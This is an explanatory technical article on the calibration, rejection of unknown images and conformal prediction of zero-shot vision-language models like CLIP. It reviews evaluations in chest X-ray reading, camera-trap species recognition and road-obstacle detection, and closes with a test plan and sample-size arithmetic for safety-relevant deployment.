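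Recent figures for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image network are fairly good on average. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) divides the classes of 11 datasets into two halves and reports an average ECE of 3.6% on one half and 4.4% on the other. The highest value in each half, 8.4% and 9.1%, was for satellite images. For a less accurate CLIP model, which was right on 56% of images on average, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports an average ECE of 5.4% over 11 datasets, ranging from 2.0% to 14.8%. The average is therefore of little use to someone with one particular task, because they cannot tell where in that range the task lies without labelled images.

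Methods that raise accuracy can make confidence less reliable. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model on the unlabelled images it has to classify. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), an adaptation method called TPS raised CLIP's accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 63.2%, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.0% to 28.5%. The paper found that several such methods concentrate the probability on fewer labels, which increases confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Someone using confidence to decide which images to check would probably have been better off with the less accurate, unadapted model.

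### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number *T* before softmax:

p(class *i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *zᵢ* is the score of class *i*, which for CLIP is 100 times the cosine. In the example above, zebra led by 3 and had a probability of 91%. With *T* = 1.5 it leads by 2, and its probability is 7.39/9.39, or 79%. A *T* below one makes the model more confident. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. To find *T*, one takes labelled images and picks the value that gives their correct labels the highest probability overall, as measured by the average logarithm.

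A zero-shot user has no labelled images of the task. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted *T* once for each model on ImageNet and used it on other datasets. The table gives the average ECE over three datasets for four of their nine models.

| Model and pretraining data | No scaling | *T* from ImageNet | *T* from the task's own labels |
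|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-400M | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ViT-H-14, LAION-2B | 3.7% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

For most models, a temperature taken from another task removed much of the calibration error, though using labels from the task itself always reduced it more. The last row shows that a model with little pretraining data can be badly overconfident or underconfident before correction.

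ImageNet is a favourable dataset for fitting *T*, since its 1,000 classes cover many of the things in other datasets. Tu and colleagues also tried a harder case, fitting *T* on the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 and testing on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ECE still fell considerably. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" and testing on narrow ones such as "backpack" also worked, as did the reverse, though not quite as well as fitting on classes of the same breadth as the test classes. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough, which is plausible because only one number has to be fitted. After scaling, the average ECE was about 5% for the vision-language models and 15% for the ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise reports that a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs also works on altered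 test sets for CLIP, but not clearly for other models.

The good results depend on how the model was trained. CLIP's training uses softmax to compare captions against one another for each image. SigLIP's training scores every image-text pair separately, so its scores were never fitted to a choice among labels. In *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of recognising everyday postures, scaling the scores by a single temperature helped CLIP-type models more than SigLIP.

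### When tuning separates seen from unseen classes

The transfer is much less dependable after the model is tuned. In prompt tuning, a few learned vectors replace the words "a photo of a" in front of the class name. Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned CLIP in three ways, using 16 labelled images per class from half the classes in each dataset. In the table, these classes are labelled seen and the rest unseen, although CLIP's pretraining data may have included both.

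| Model | ECE on seen classes | ECE on unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| CoOp | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MaPLe | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| MaPLe with temperature scaling | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| KgCoOp | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| KgCoOp with temperature scaling | 8.8% | 5.2% |

The tuned models tended to be underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on unseen ones. A single temperature cannot correct both, because one that raises confidence on seen classes also raises it on unseen ones, where it is already too high.

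The table is weak evidence on temperature scaling. Accuracy differs between the scaled and unscaled versions of each method, which scaling cannot cause, so the rows do not come from the same trained models. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison, though only for one tuning method on ImageNet. Fitting a temperature on seen classes lowered ECE on those classes from 4.8% to 1.9% but raised it on unseen classes from 1.6% to 3.9%. The paper also found that a tuned model is more overconfident on classes whose text vectors lie farther from those of the seen classes. Its remedy lowers confidence in proportion to that distance. In tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, this remedy reduced CoOp's ECE on unseen classes from 12.5% to 7.0%, still well above untuned CLIP's 4.4%.

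Most of these studies, including those from 2026, use CLIP networks from 2021. None of the figures above covers general multimodal models that answer in words. Despite its name, calibrated stacking does not help here, because it only balances seen against unseen classes.

### Rejecting an image by its best match

All the ECE figures come from images of listed classes. If an image shows a teapot and every label is an animal, the right confidence in each label is zero, and a temperature fitted on animal images does not bring it to zero.

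Ming and colleagues proposed a simple score for rejection called maximum concept matching. It is the highest softmax probability over the candidate labels, but computed from the plain cosines without multiplying them by 100:

*S*(*x*) = maxᵢ exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

where *sᵢ* is the cosine between the image and label *i*. With three candidates, a zebra photograph with cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.356. A teapot with 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.338, so a threshold of 0.345 accepts the first and rejects the second. The score mainly measures how far the best cosine stands above the average one. Ming and colleagues observed that an image of an unknown class tends to have similar cosines with all the labels. They prove that, if this holds, softmax with a high enough temperature lets through no more unknown images than the largest cosine alone does.

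Results on real images show the same pattern on average. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates, the largest cosine alone accepted 69.1% of unknown images, and maximum concept matching accepted 42.7%. However, the maximum concept matching score still depends only on differences between cosines, so it cannot separate the teapot from the zebra in the first example, where the largest cosine led by 0.03 for both.

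These percentages are false-positive rates at 95% recall (FPR95), the share of unknown images that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of images of listed classes. A lower FPR95 is better. The other common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random image of a listed class scores higher than a random unknown one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

At an FPR95 of 42.7%, the share of accepted images that are unknown depends on how common unknown images are. If they make up 100 of every 1,000 images, the system accepts 855 images of listed classes and 43 unknown ones, so about 5% of accepted images are unknown. If they make up half of all images, the share rises to 31%. An accepted image can also get the wrong label, since the same model classified only about 67% of the ImageNet images correctly.

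Setting the threshold to give 95% recall requires images of the listed classes, which a user with newly described classes may not have. The 95% is also an average, so the system could reach it while rejecting most images of one class.

### Adding labels that should lose

Another approach adds negative labels, which an unknown image can match instead of a candidate class. *TINS* (2026) describes the standard method, which selects these labels from WordNet words that lie far from the candidate classes. The score is the share of the softmax weight that falls on the candidates. Suppose "kettle" is a negative label and has a cosine of 0.24 with the teapot photograph, while zebra, horse and leopard have 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17 as before. With CLIP's factor of 100, kettle gets about 98% of the weight. The three animals share the other 2%, so the system rejects the image.

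This works less well for an okapi. "Okapi" lies close to "zebra", so a procedure that looks for distant words will not select it as a negative label, and the photograph may fit "zebra" better than any label the procedure does select. Some methods ask a language model for extra labels instead. According to *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), one such method uses different prompts for unknown classes that are similar to the candidates and for those that are not, so the user has to guess which kind will turn up.

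### Near and far unknown classes

Researchers call unknown classes "far" if they have little in common with the candidate classes, such as textures when the candidates are animals, and "near" if they resemble the candidates, such as wolves when the candidates include dogs. The table gives FPR95 for maximum concept matching and for a negative-label method from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of ImageNet classes chosen to resemble each other.

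| Method | Candidate classes | Far unknown classes | Near unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | ImageNet-10 | 0.3% (nature, scenes, textures) | 5.0% (ImageNet-20) |
| Maximum concept matching | ImageNet-20 | 2.6% (nature, scenes, textures) | 12.9% (ImageNet-10) |
| Negative labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% (handwritten digits) | 37.3% (CIFAR-100) |
| Negative labels | CIFAR-100 | 0.0% (handwritten digits) | 60.1% (CIFAR-10) |

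The two methods were tested on different images, so the table does not show which is better. In every row, though, the near classes are far harder to reject. Handwritten digits are a particularly easy test because a system can tell them from photographs by style alone. The negative-label method also accepted 60.9% of the images in NINCO, a set of near unknown classes in the OpenOOD benchmark, compared with 18.2% of textures.

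*COOkeD* (2025) compared five earlier CLIP-based methods and found a wide gap between near and far unknown classes for all of them. When the candidates were kinds of texture and the unknown classes were near, none exceeded an AUROC of 70%. On its more specialised datasets, negative labels often did worse than maximum concept matching. Detection of near classes was also more than ten points worse with 1,000 ImageNet candidates than with 200, even though the unknown images were the same.

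Most published successes are therefore on the easier problem. Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.08% with car models as candidates, but the unknown images showed nature, scenes and textures. The result does not measure how often the system would accept an unlisted car model, which is a more likely mistake in practice. *COOkeD* narrows the gap by adding a classifier trained on labelled images of the candidates, but the candidates are then no longer unseen classes.

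### Conformal prediction

Instead of one label with a confidence, a system can return a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction does this for any classifier, however poorly calibrated. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, applied the usual form to CLIP. It has four steps:

1. Set aside *N* labelled images from the task that played no part in training.
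2. Give each image a score that is high when the model does badly on it. The simplest is one minus the probability of the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each label would have if it were correct, and return every label at or below the threshold.

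Suppose there are nine held-out images with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. For a new image with zebra at 0.50, horse at 0.35 and leopard at 0.15, the system returns zebra and horse.

If the new image is drawn in the same way as the nine held-out images, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the held-out and new images is equally likely. The model's pretraining does not affect this assumption. A poor model still reaches the chosen rate but needs larger sets. Tuning the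 model on the held-out labels would break the assumption, because the model would then do better on those images than on new ones.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets, holding out half the images in each test set and repeating every test with 20 random splits. Coverage is the share of label sets that contain the correct label. The class gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between each class's coverage and the target.

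| Model and score | Coverage, 90% target | Labels per set | Class gap | Labels per set, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one minus probability | 90.0% | 10.8 | 9.8 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16, one minus probability | 89.9% | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16, cumulative probability | 90.0% | 9.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| ViT-B/16, one minus probability, with Conf-OT | 90.0% | 4.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

The score in the third row adds up the probabilities from the top label down to the correct one. Conf-OT, the paper's own method, adjusts the scores of held-out and new images together so that each class's predicted share matches its share of the held-out labels. It made the sets about 20% smaller while keeping the coverage, but it needs a batch of new images.

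Coverage matches the target, but higher targets require larger sets. In the second row, raising the target from 90% to 95% nearly doubled the set size. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) also found coverage of about 95% at that target using CLIP, with sets averaging between 1.4 and 24.7 labels depending on the dataset. A person checking the answer can use a set of one or two labels but may get little help from a set of 25.

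### Where the coverage guarantee stops

The guarantee is an average over all images. With ten equally common classes, a system could reach 90% coverage by always including the correct label for nine classes and never for the tenth. The differences between classes in the table suggest that coverage varies a great deal by class, although some of this variation is due to chance. For a class with 20 test images and a true coverage of 90%, chance alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about seven percentage points.

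A class added after the threshold was set has no images among the held-out ones, so exchangeability fails for it. If the model never gives the new label a probability above 0.20, the correct label's score for images of that class is always at least 0.80. This is above the example's threshold of 0.70, so the set never includes the correct label. The threshold was calculated without the new class, so the method cannot detect this failure. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues drew held-out and test images from the same datasets, so they did not test this case. Restoring the guarantee would require labelled images of the new class, which would remove the main advantage of zero-shot recognition.

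A set of listed labels can never contain the right label for an image of an unknown class. If one image in ten is of an unknown class and coverage on the rest is 90%, overall coverage is 81%. The set may be empty when no label has enough probability, which could be a signal to reject the image. But the teapot image that the model gives a 91% probability of being a zebra would produce the set "zebra" alone, as a clear photograph of a zebra would.

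Using the size of the prediction set to decide when to abstain is therefore risky. Suppose a system answers only when the set has one label and passes every other image to a person. Of 100 images, 50 might have one-label sets, 40 of them correct, while the other 50 have larger sets that all contain the right label. Coverage is 90% as promised, but the system is wrong on 20% of the images it answers itself. Anyone using this rule has to measure the error rate on the answered images separately. If a rejection step comes first, the held-out images have to pass through it before they are used to set the conformal threshold, because the images that remain after rejection are not a random sample of all images.

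## Evaluations in medicine, wildlife monitoring and driving

Tests on X-rays, camera-trap pictures and road scenes come closer to real use than tests on web photographs, but how close depends on the study's design. A retrospective study runs a system on archived data. A prospective study finalizes the system before collecting new cases. A study in live operation measures what happens when people or vehicles act on the output. All the evaluations described here, of systems that read chest X-rays, recognise species or detect objects on the road, are retrospective, so they measure how often a system errs on stored images but not what happens after an error.

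### How CheXzero scores an X-ray

Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) adapted CLIP to chest X-rays in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*. They built their model, CheXzero, by training CLIP further on a Boston collection of 377,110 X-rays, each paired with a radiologist's written summary. These summaries replaced web captions, so nobody had to label the images separately.

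CLIP's usual softmax makes the candidate labels compete, which does not suit X-rays because one patient can have several diseases. CheXzero instead compares two phrases for each finding, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "no pleural effusion". If the image scores *s*₊ with the first phrase and *s*₋ with the second, the probability of the finding is

*p* = exp(*s*₊) / [exp(*s*₊) + exp(*s*₋)]

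With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, *p* is 0.73. The system repeats this for every finding, so it can report both an effusion and an enlarged heart in the same image.

The method depends on the word "no", which general CLIP models handle badly. If the word had no effect on the text encoding, both phrases would have the same vector and every image would get a probability of 0.5. But radiologists often write that a finding is absent, so CheXzero had many examples to learn from. Even a small effect on the scores is enough to rank images correctly, provided it is consistent. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* describes CT-CLIP, which uses the same pairs of phrases on three-dimensional chest scans.

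### The comparison with radiologists

The main test compared CheXzero with three radiologists on five findings in the same 500 X-rays from Stanford. Tiu and colleagues measured agreement with the reference labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Across the findings, CheXzero averaged 0.523 and the radiologists 0.530. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.043 to 0.034, which rules out a large average difference in either direction.

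This result needed more labels than the name "zero-shot" suggests. CheXzero's answer is an average over ten versions of the model saved during training, and the best single version scored only 0.473. Tiu and colleagues used a separate set of labelled Stanford images to help choose the ten versions and to set the probability above which each finding counts as present, so the thresholds were fitted to the hospital that supplied the test. Anyone adding a new finding would have to collect images labelled for it or guess the threshold.

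Like many of CLIP's classes, the findings were unseen only in that they had no labels, since the training reports describe many of them. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that CheXzero cannot be expected to recognise a condition that the reports never mention, and that it may fail if the prompt and the reports use different terms for the same condition.

### Another hospital and rarer findings

A second test used 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and measured AUROC, which shows how well the scores separate images with a finding from those without it. On the five findings from the Stanford test, CheXzero's average AUROC was 0.90 in Spain and 0.89 at Stanford, so it ranked the images about equally well in both places. However, AUROC does not use a threshold, so the result does not show whether thresholds fitted at Stanford would work in Spain.

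CheXzero's wider results were more mixed. Its AUROC was at least 0.9 for six of the 57 findings with more than 50 images each, and below 0.7 for 19. The table compares CheXzero with CheXNet, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled PadChest images.

| Label | CheXzero | CheXNet |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.871 | 0.840 |
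| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| No finding | 0.755 | 0.871 |
| Lesion | 0.651 | 0.707 |

CheXzero was ahead on three labels and far behind on pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. Its weakness on small signs may be partly due to image size, because it shrinks every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, while the radiologists in the Stanford test saw the X-rays at full resolution.

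A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when the finding is rare. "Multiple nodules" occurs in 102 of the 39,053 PadChest images. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,900 false ones. A radiologist would have to check about 43 flagged images, on average, to find one true case.

### Which patients the model misses

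An average over all patients can hide large differences between groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran CheXzero on archived X-rays from Boston, Stanford, Bethesda, Spain and Vietnam. They compared groups by underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy or whose finding it misses.

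On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero detected fluid around the lung with an AUROC of 0.938 and did about as well on two other findings. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than those of three radiologists who read the same images. This comparison is valuable because it controls for the difficulty of the images. If a disease is harder to see in younger patients, the radiologists should miss it more often in them too. However, the sample is small. About 5% of the images in the whole Stanford collection show Black patients, so about 36 of the 666 would, and fewer still would show a Black patient with a particular finding.

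The Boston collection is much larger, with 55,611 images of Black patients. In this collection, CheXzero wrongly labelled women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others, and the rate was even higher for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. CheXzero was trained on this collection, so these results don't show how it performs at a new hospital, but Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in the Stanford, Bethesda and Vietnamese data.

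Groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms. One would expect this if the model gave some groups systematically "healthier" scores and applied the same threshold to everyone. A separate threshold for each group could even out the misses, but would cause more false alarms in the groups that now have few. It would not help if the model were also worse at ranking the images within a group.

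Yang and colleagues examined rarer findings using 48 from PadChest that each had more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7. Miss rates differed by more than five percentage points between men and women on 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults on 45. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 seems far too narrow. If the 102 images of multiple nodules were split evenly between men and women, the standard error of the difference would be nearly ten points. The pattern across many findings is therefore better evidence than any single gap.

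In a further test, a simple classifier trained on the model's image vectors recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUROC of 0.94. Radiologists did little better than guessing on race. The vectors clearly contain information about race and age, but that does not prove that this information causes the missed diagnoses.

Classifiers trained on labels also underdiagnose women and Black patients, according to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, so dropping the labels did not introduce the bias. Results for general models that answer in words are less clear. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases, each in eight versions that differed in the patient's stated race and sex. One racial group had significantly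 lower accuracy in ten instances, and in four of these the group was Black patients. An even spread across the four racial groups would give two or three instances each, so ten instances are too few to establish a pattern. No significant differences remained when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Species absent from the training set

Wildlife offers a cleaner test of unseen classes, because researchers can use biologists' species lists to decide what to remove from the training data. *BioCLIP* held out 400 threatened or near-threatened species from training and used 30 images of each for testing. The model trained on 10 million images of other organisms, partly labelled with full taxonomic names. For the black-billed magpie this name is "Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae *Pica hudsonia*". A model trained without pictures of this species may still have trained on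 pictures of other members of the crow family, Corvidae, and so learned to link that part of the name with their appearance.

The table shows accuracy on the 400 removed species with different kinds of name. Guessing would give 0.25%.

| Name given to BioCLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific | 30.1% |
| Common | 31.6% |
| Full taxonomic | 34.1% |
| Scientific and common | 37.0% |
| Full taxonomic and common | 38.0% |

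Replacing the scientific name with the full taxonomic name added four points, but only one point when the common name was also included. With common names alone, the original CLIP scored 31.8%, about the same as BioCLIP. BioCLIP therefore did better than CLIP on these species only when it was given fuller names.

BioCLIP started from CLIP's weights, so removing the 400 species guarantees only that they were absent from its later biological training. Within that limit, the test shows real transfer, but also that names are a weak substitute for pictures. BioCLIP reached 44.9% when given one photograph per species instead of a name, and 65.7% when given five.

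Its successor, BioCLIP 2, scored 76.8% on the same images. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025, *BioCLIP 2*) trained it on 214 million images and used digital fingerprints to keep the test images out, but they do not report removing the test species. Their training data covers 77% of all threatened species, so it probably includes other pictures of many of the 400 in the test. The rise from 38.0% to 76.8% is useful to anyone who needs to identify these animals, but it does not measure progress on unseen species.

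### From good photographs to camera traps

Gu and colleagues compared the two BioCLIP models on camera-trap pictures and on more carefully framed ones. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when something moves, and the animal may be far away, half out of the frame or lit only by a flash.

| Test | Guessing | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds | 0.2% | 58.8% | 74.9% |
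| Rare species | 0.3% | 37.1% | 76.8% |
| Camera traps, average of five collections | 3.5% | 31.7% | 53.9% |

BioCLIP 2 was least accurate on camera-trap pictures, even though these had by far the fewest candidate species. Its accuracy on them ranged from 42.6% for island wildlife to 68.5% for the ENA24 collection. Camera-trap pictures make up only about 0.3% of its training images, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

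Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 camera traps. It was right more than 90% of the time at 161 of them, but only between 50% and 80% at another 162. They had made the task easier by using a detection program to crop each picture to the animal, letting the model choose only among species known to occur at that camera, and analysing species with fewer than ten pictures in a period separately. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which cropping improved classification.

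Across these studies and Li and Zhang's, which found 35% accuracy with 154 candidate species, the same model's camera-trap accuracy ranges from about a third to more than nine tenths. Accuracy depends on the site, the cropping and the list of candidates, so a single published figure is of little use to someone setting up a new camera. According to Jeon and colleagues, predicting at which sites the model will work well is an open problem.

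They also imitated long-term use by replaying archived pictures in order of date. They trained the model on a site's labelled pictures up to a certain month and tested it on the next period. The study is still retrospective, but this order keeps later pictures out of the training. On 20 of the cameras, average accuracy was 75.8% without local training. Ordinary training on the local pictures lowered it to 53.2%, because some species had very few pictures and both the animals and the background changed with the seasons. A more careful method, which adjusted fewer of the model's weights and compensated for rare species, raised the average to 82.2%, but brought little or no gain at sites where the model already did well. Collecting local labels is therefore not a safe remedy unless someone also tests the updated model on later pictures.

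### Unusual objects on the road

A car's vision system has to locate objects as well as name them. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024), in *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, tested four such detectors on recorded street scenes containing out-of-place objects such as bottles, sledges, tree stumps and stuffed toys. They used general phrases such as "objects on road" because nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance.

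The table gives results on RoadObstacle21, a set of 447 images with 557 objects. YOLOv8, in the last row, is an ordinary detector with a fixed list of classes.

| Detector | Found | Missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, two prompts combined afterwards | 457 | 100 | 18% | 350 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 278 | 279 | 50% | 39 |
| YOLO-World | 164 | 393 | 71% | 359 |
| YOLOv8 | 412 | 145 | 26% | 3,994 |

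The best detector missed almost one object in five, and 43% of the boxes it drew were false alarms. OmDet-Turbo gave far fewer false alarms but missed half the objects. The detectors would probably do worse on new roads, because Ilyas and colleagues chose the phrases and prompt weights based on how well they worked on these datasets. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

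Distance matters because an object twice as far away looks half as tall. Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which combines misses, false alarms and how well the boxes fit. Grounding DINO scored 84% on large objects, 71% on medium ones and 36% on small ones. Ilyas and colleagues also observed that the detectors often did worse on small objects far from the camera. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so it needs to detect objects while they are still far enough away for it to brake in time.

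There is much less evidence on darkness and weather. The images include night scenes and snowstorms, and Ilyas and colleagues show examples in which a detector found every object in severe weather. But their main results combine all conditions, so they give no miss rate for night or snow.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Grounding DINO's average precision was 48% with "foreground objects" and 15% with "unexpected objects on road", although the second phrase describes the task better. Joining a different pair of phrases into one prompt gave 22%, well below either phrase alone. At one location in another dataset, changing the phrase raised the number of missed objects from 153 to 248. Where the unexpected objects were people, the detector missed 26 of 203 with the prompt "living beings", even though a box had to overlap the person by only 10% to count.

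On a third dataset, mostly of animals, the best detectors missed at least half of the marked animals. Many of the animals stood in flocks, and a car that detects one sheep should brake for the rest, so the number of missed objects is only a rough measure of danger and here overstates it. *CODA* (2022), a dataset of rare road situations, measures danger more closely because it counts an object only if it is unusual and blocks, or is about to block, the vehicle's possible path.

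*Vision and Language* (2026) proposes judging the whole scene instead. Its system computes CLIP's score for a phrase such as "hazard on the road", subtracts the score for "normal driving scene", and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough. This resembles CheXzero's method, but the second phrase describes what a safe scene contains, so the system does not rely on the word "no".

These benchmark results on recorded images are not evidence of how deployed vehicles perform. A vehicle combines many frames and often several sensors, which could remove some errors. It also processes far more images than any benchmark contains. At ten frames a second, a false alarm in one frame out of a thousand would occur 36 times an hour unless later frames corrected it. Benchmarks with an obstacle in almost every scene cannot give the rate of errors per kilometre. Measuring that rate would require driving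 logs that someone had checked, including the stretches where the detector reported nothing.

### What an error costs and who can catch it

In medicine, a missed finding can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests. A radiologist who reads every image can catch both errors. But if a hospital used the model to set aside apparently healthy patients, a radiologist might never see their images. The differences between patient groups would do the most harm in this use, because the model would wrongly set aside a larger share of ill patients in some groups than in others.

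Errors in wildlife monitoring are usually less harmful and easier to correct. The pictures stay in an archive, and an ecologist can check a sample before using the counts. The main danger is a consistent error. If the model always labels a rare species as its common relative, the species may disappear from a site's records without anyone noticing, and collecting more pictures will not correct the error.

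During a drive, there may be no time for a person to check the system's output. A missed object can cause a collision within seconds, and needless braking can cause one too. The same technology is much safer to use after the drive. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses text queries to search driving recordings for unusual obstacles so that engineers can study them. A person can dismiss a false match in a few seconds, but obstacles that the search misses may still go unstudied.

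None of these studies compares a benchmark score with accuracy in live operation, so they cannot show whether one predicts the other. They do show how well one archived test predicted another. CheXzero's average on five common findings held up in a second country but did not reflect its weaker results on other findings or the gaps in performance between patients. BioCLIP 2's accuracy on well-framed photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on camera-trap images, and its average over camera traps would be a poor predictor for any one site. Even the ranking of the road detectors changed between tests. Grounding DINO was far ahead of YOLO-World on small obstacles but slightly behind it on large animals when both had the same prompt.

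## The tests needed before safety-relevant use

A zero-shot recogniser's score at one site or on one list of classes has often been a poor guide to the next, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to test it on their own classes and at their own site. Suppose a motorway tunnel has 80 fixed cameras and an open-vocabulary detector, which draws a box around anything that matches a typed phrase. The vendor tested it on twelve hazards, such as stopped cars, pedestrians and tyres. When the detector finds a hazard, the system lowers the speed limit and alerts the control room. After several ladders fall off vans, the tunnel operator takes a few seconds to add "ladder" to the list. The detector starts to draw boxes around ladders, but nobody knows yet how many it misses.

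### What to test

The table sets out a test plan for a system of this kind.

| Test | What the tester does | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Looks for each test class in the pretraining captions and images | Apparent skill on new classes that comes from captioned pictures of them |
| Results by class and by distance | Counts misses for each class, then compares classes near to and far from the seen ones | A good average that hides a class the system nearly always misses |
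| Seen, unseen and unknown classes together | Mixes all three kinds of image and allows every label as an answer | New classes that get old names, and unlisted objects that get any name |
| Change of wording | Repeats the test with synonyms and other sentence forms | A result that holds for one phrase only |
| Nearest-class baseline | Uses the most similar old label in place of the new one | A new label that adds nothing |
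| Calibration and rejection | Compares confidence with accuracy and counts accepted unknown images | Confident errors that no threshold would stop |
| Images from the place of use | Takes pictures with the installed cameras, in all the conditions they work in | Domain shift |
| Monitoring after release | Compares the output with a separate record of what happened | Changes in the site, the objects or the model since the test |

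Searching the training data serves a different purpose for a user than for a researcher. Web captions often mention ladders, so "ladder" is hardly an unseen class, which is good for the tunnel operator. But the operator can then learn little from a good result on ladders about the next label, which captions may rarely mention. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the tester cannot tell common labels from rare ones and should not count any class as new.

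The tester has to fix the wording and the threshold before looking at the results. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad detector by luck. If someone tries ten phrases and keeps the best one, that chance rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the phrases' results are independent. In practice the results are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still above 5%. The tester can try several phrases on one set of images, as long as they then test the chosen phrase on a new set.

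The baseline and the new label need to be tested on the same images. If "ladder" and the old label "plank" differ on 20 images, and "ladder" is right on 15 of them, two equally good labels would split at least this unevenly about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would be no evidence that the typed word helps.

### How many images a claim needs

If a detector misses a share *p* of all ladders, the chance that it finds every ladder in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough images for this chance to be at most 5%:

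*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*. The last column of the table shows how many images the tester needs if the plan allows one miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Images needed with no miss | Images needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester must choose the column before the test begins. Someone who plans for 2,995 images, sees a miss and then continues to 4,742 gives the detector two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

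A test that allows no misses can also fail a good detector. A detector that misses 0.01% of ladders, a tenth of the limit, still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one ladder in 2,995 images. A vendor who expects to pass would be wise to plan for a test that uses more images and allows a few misses.

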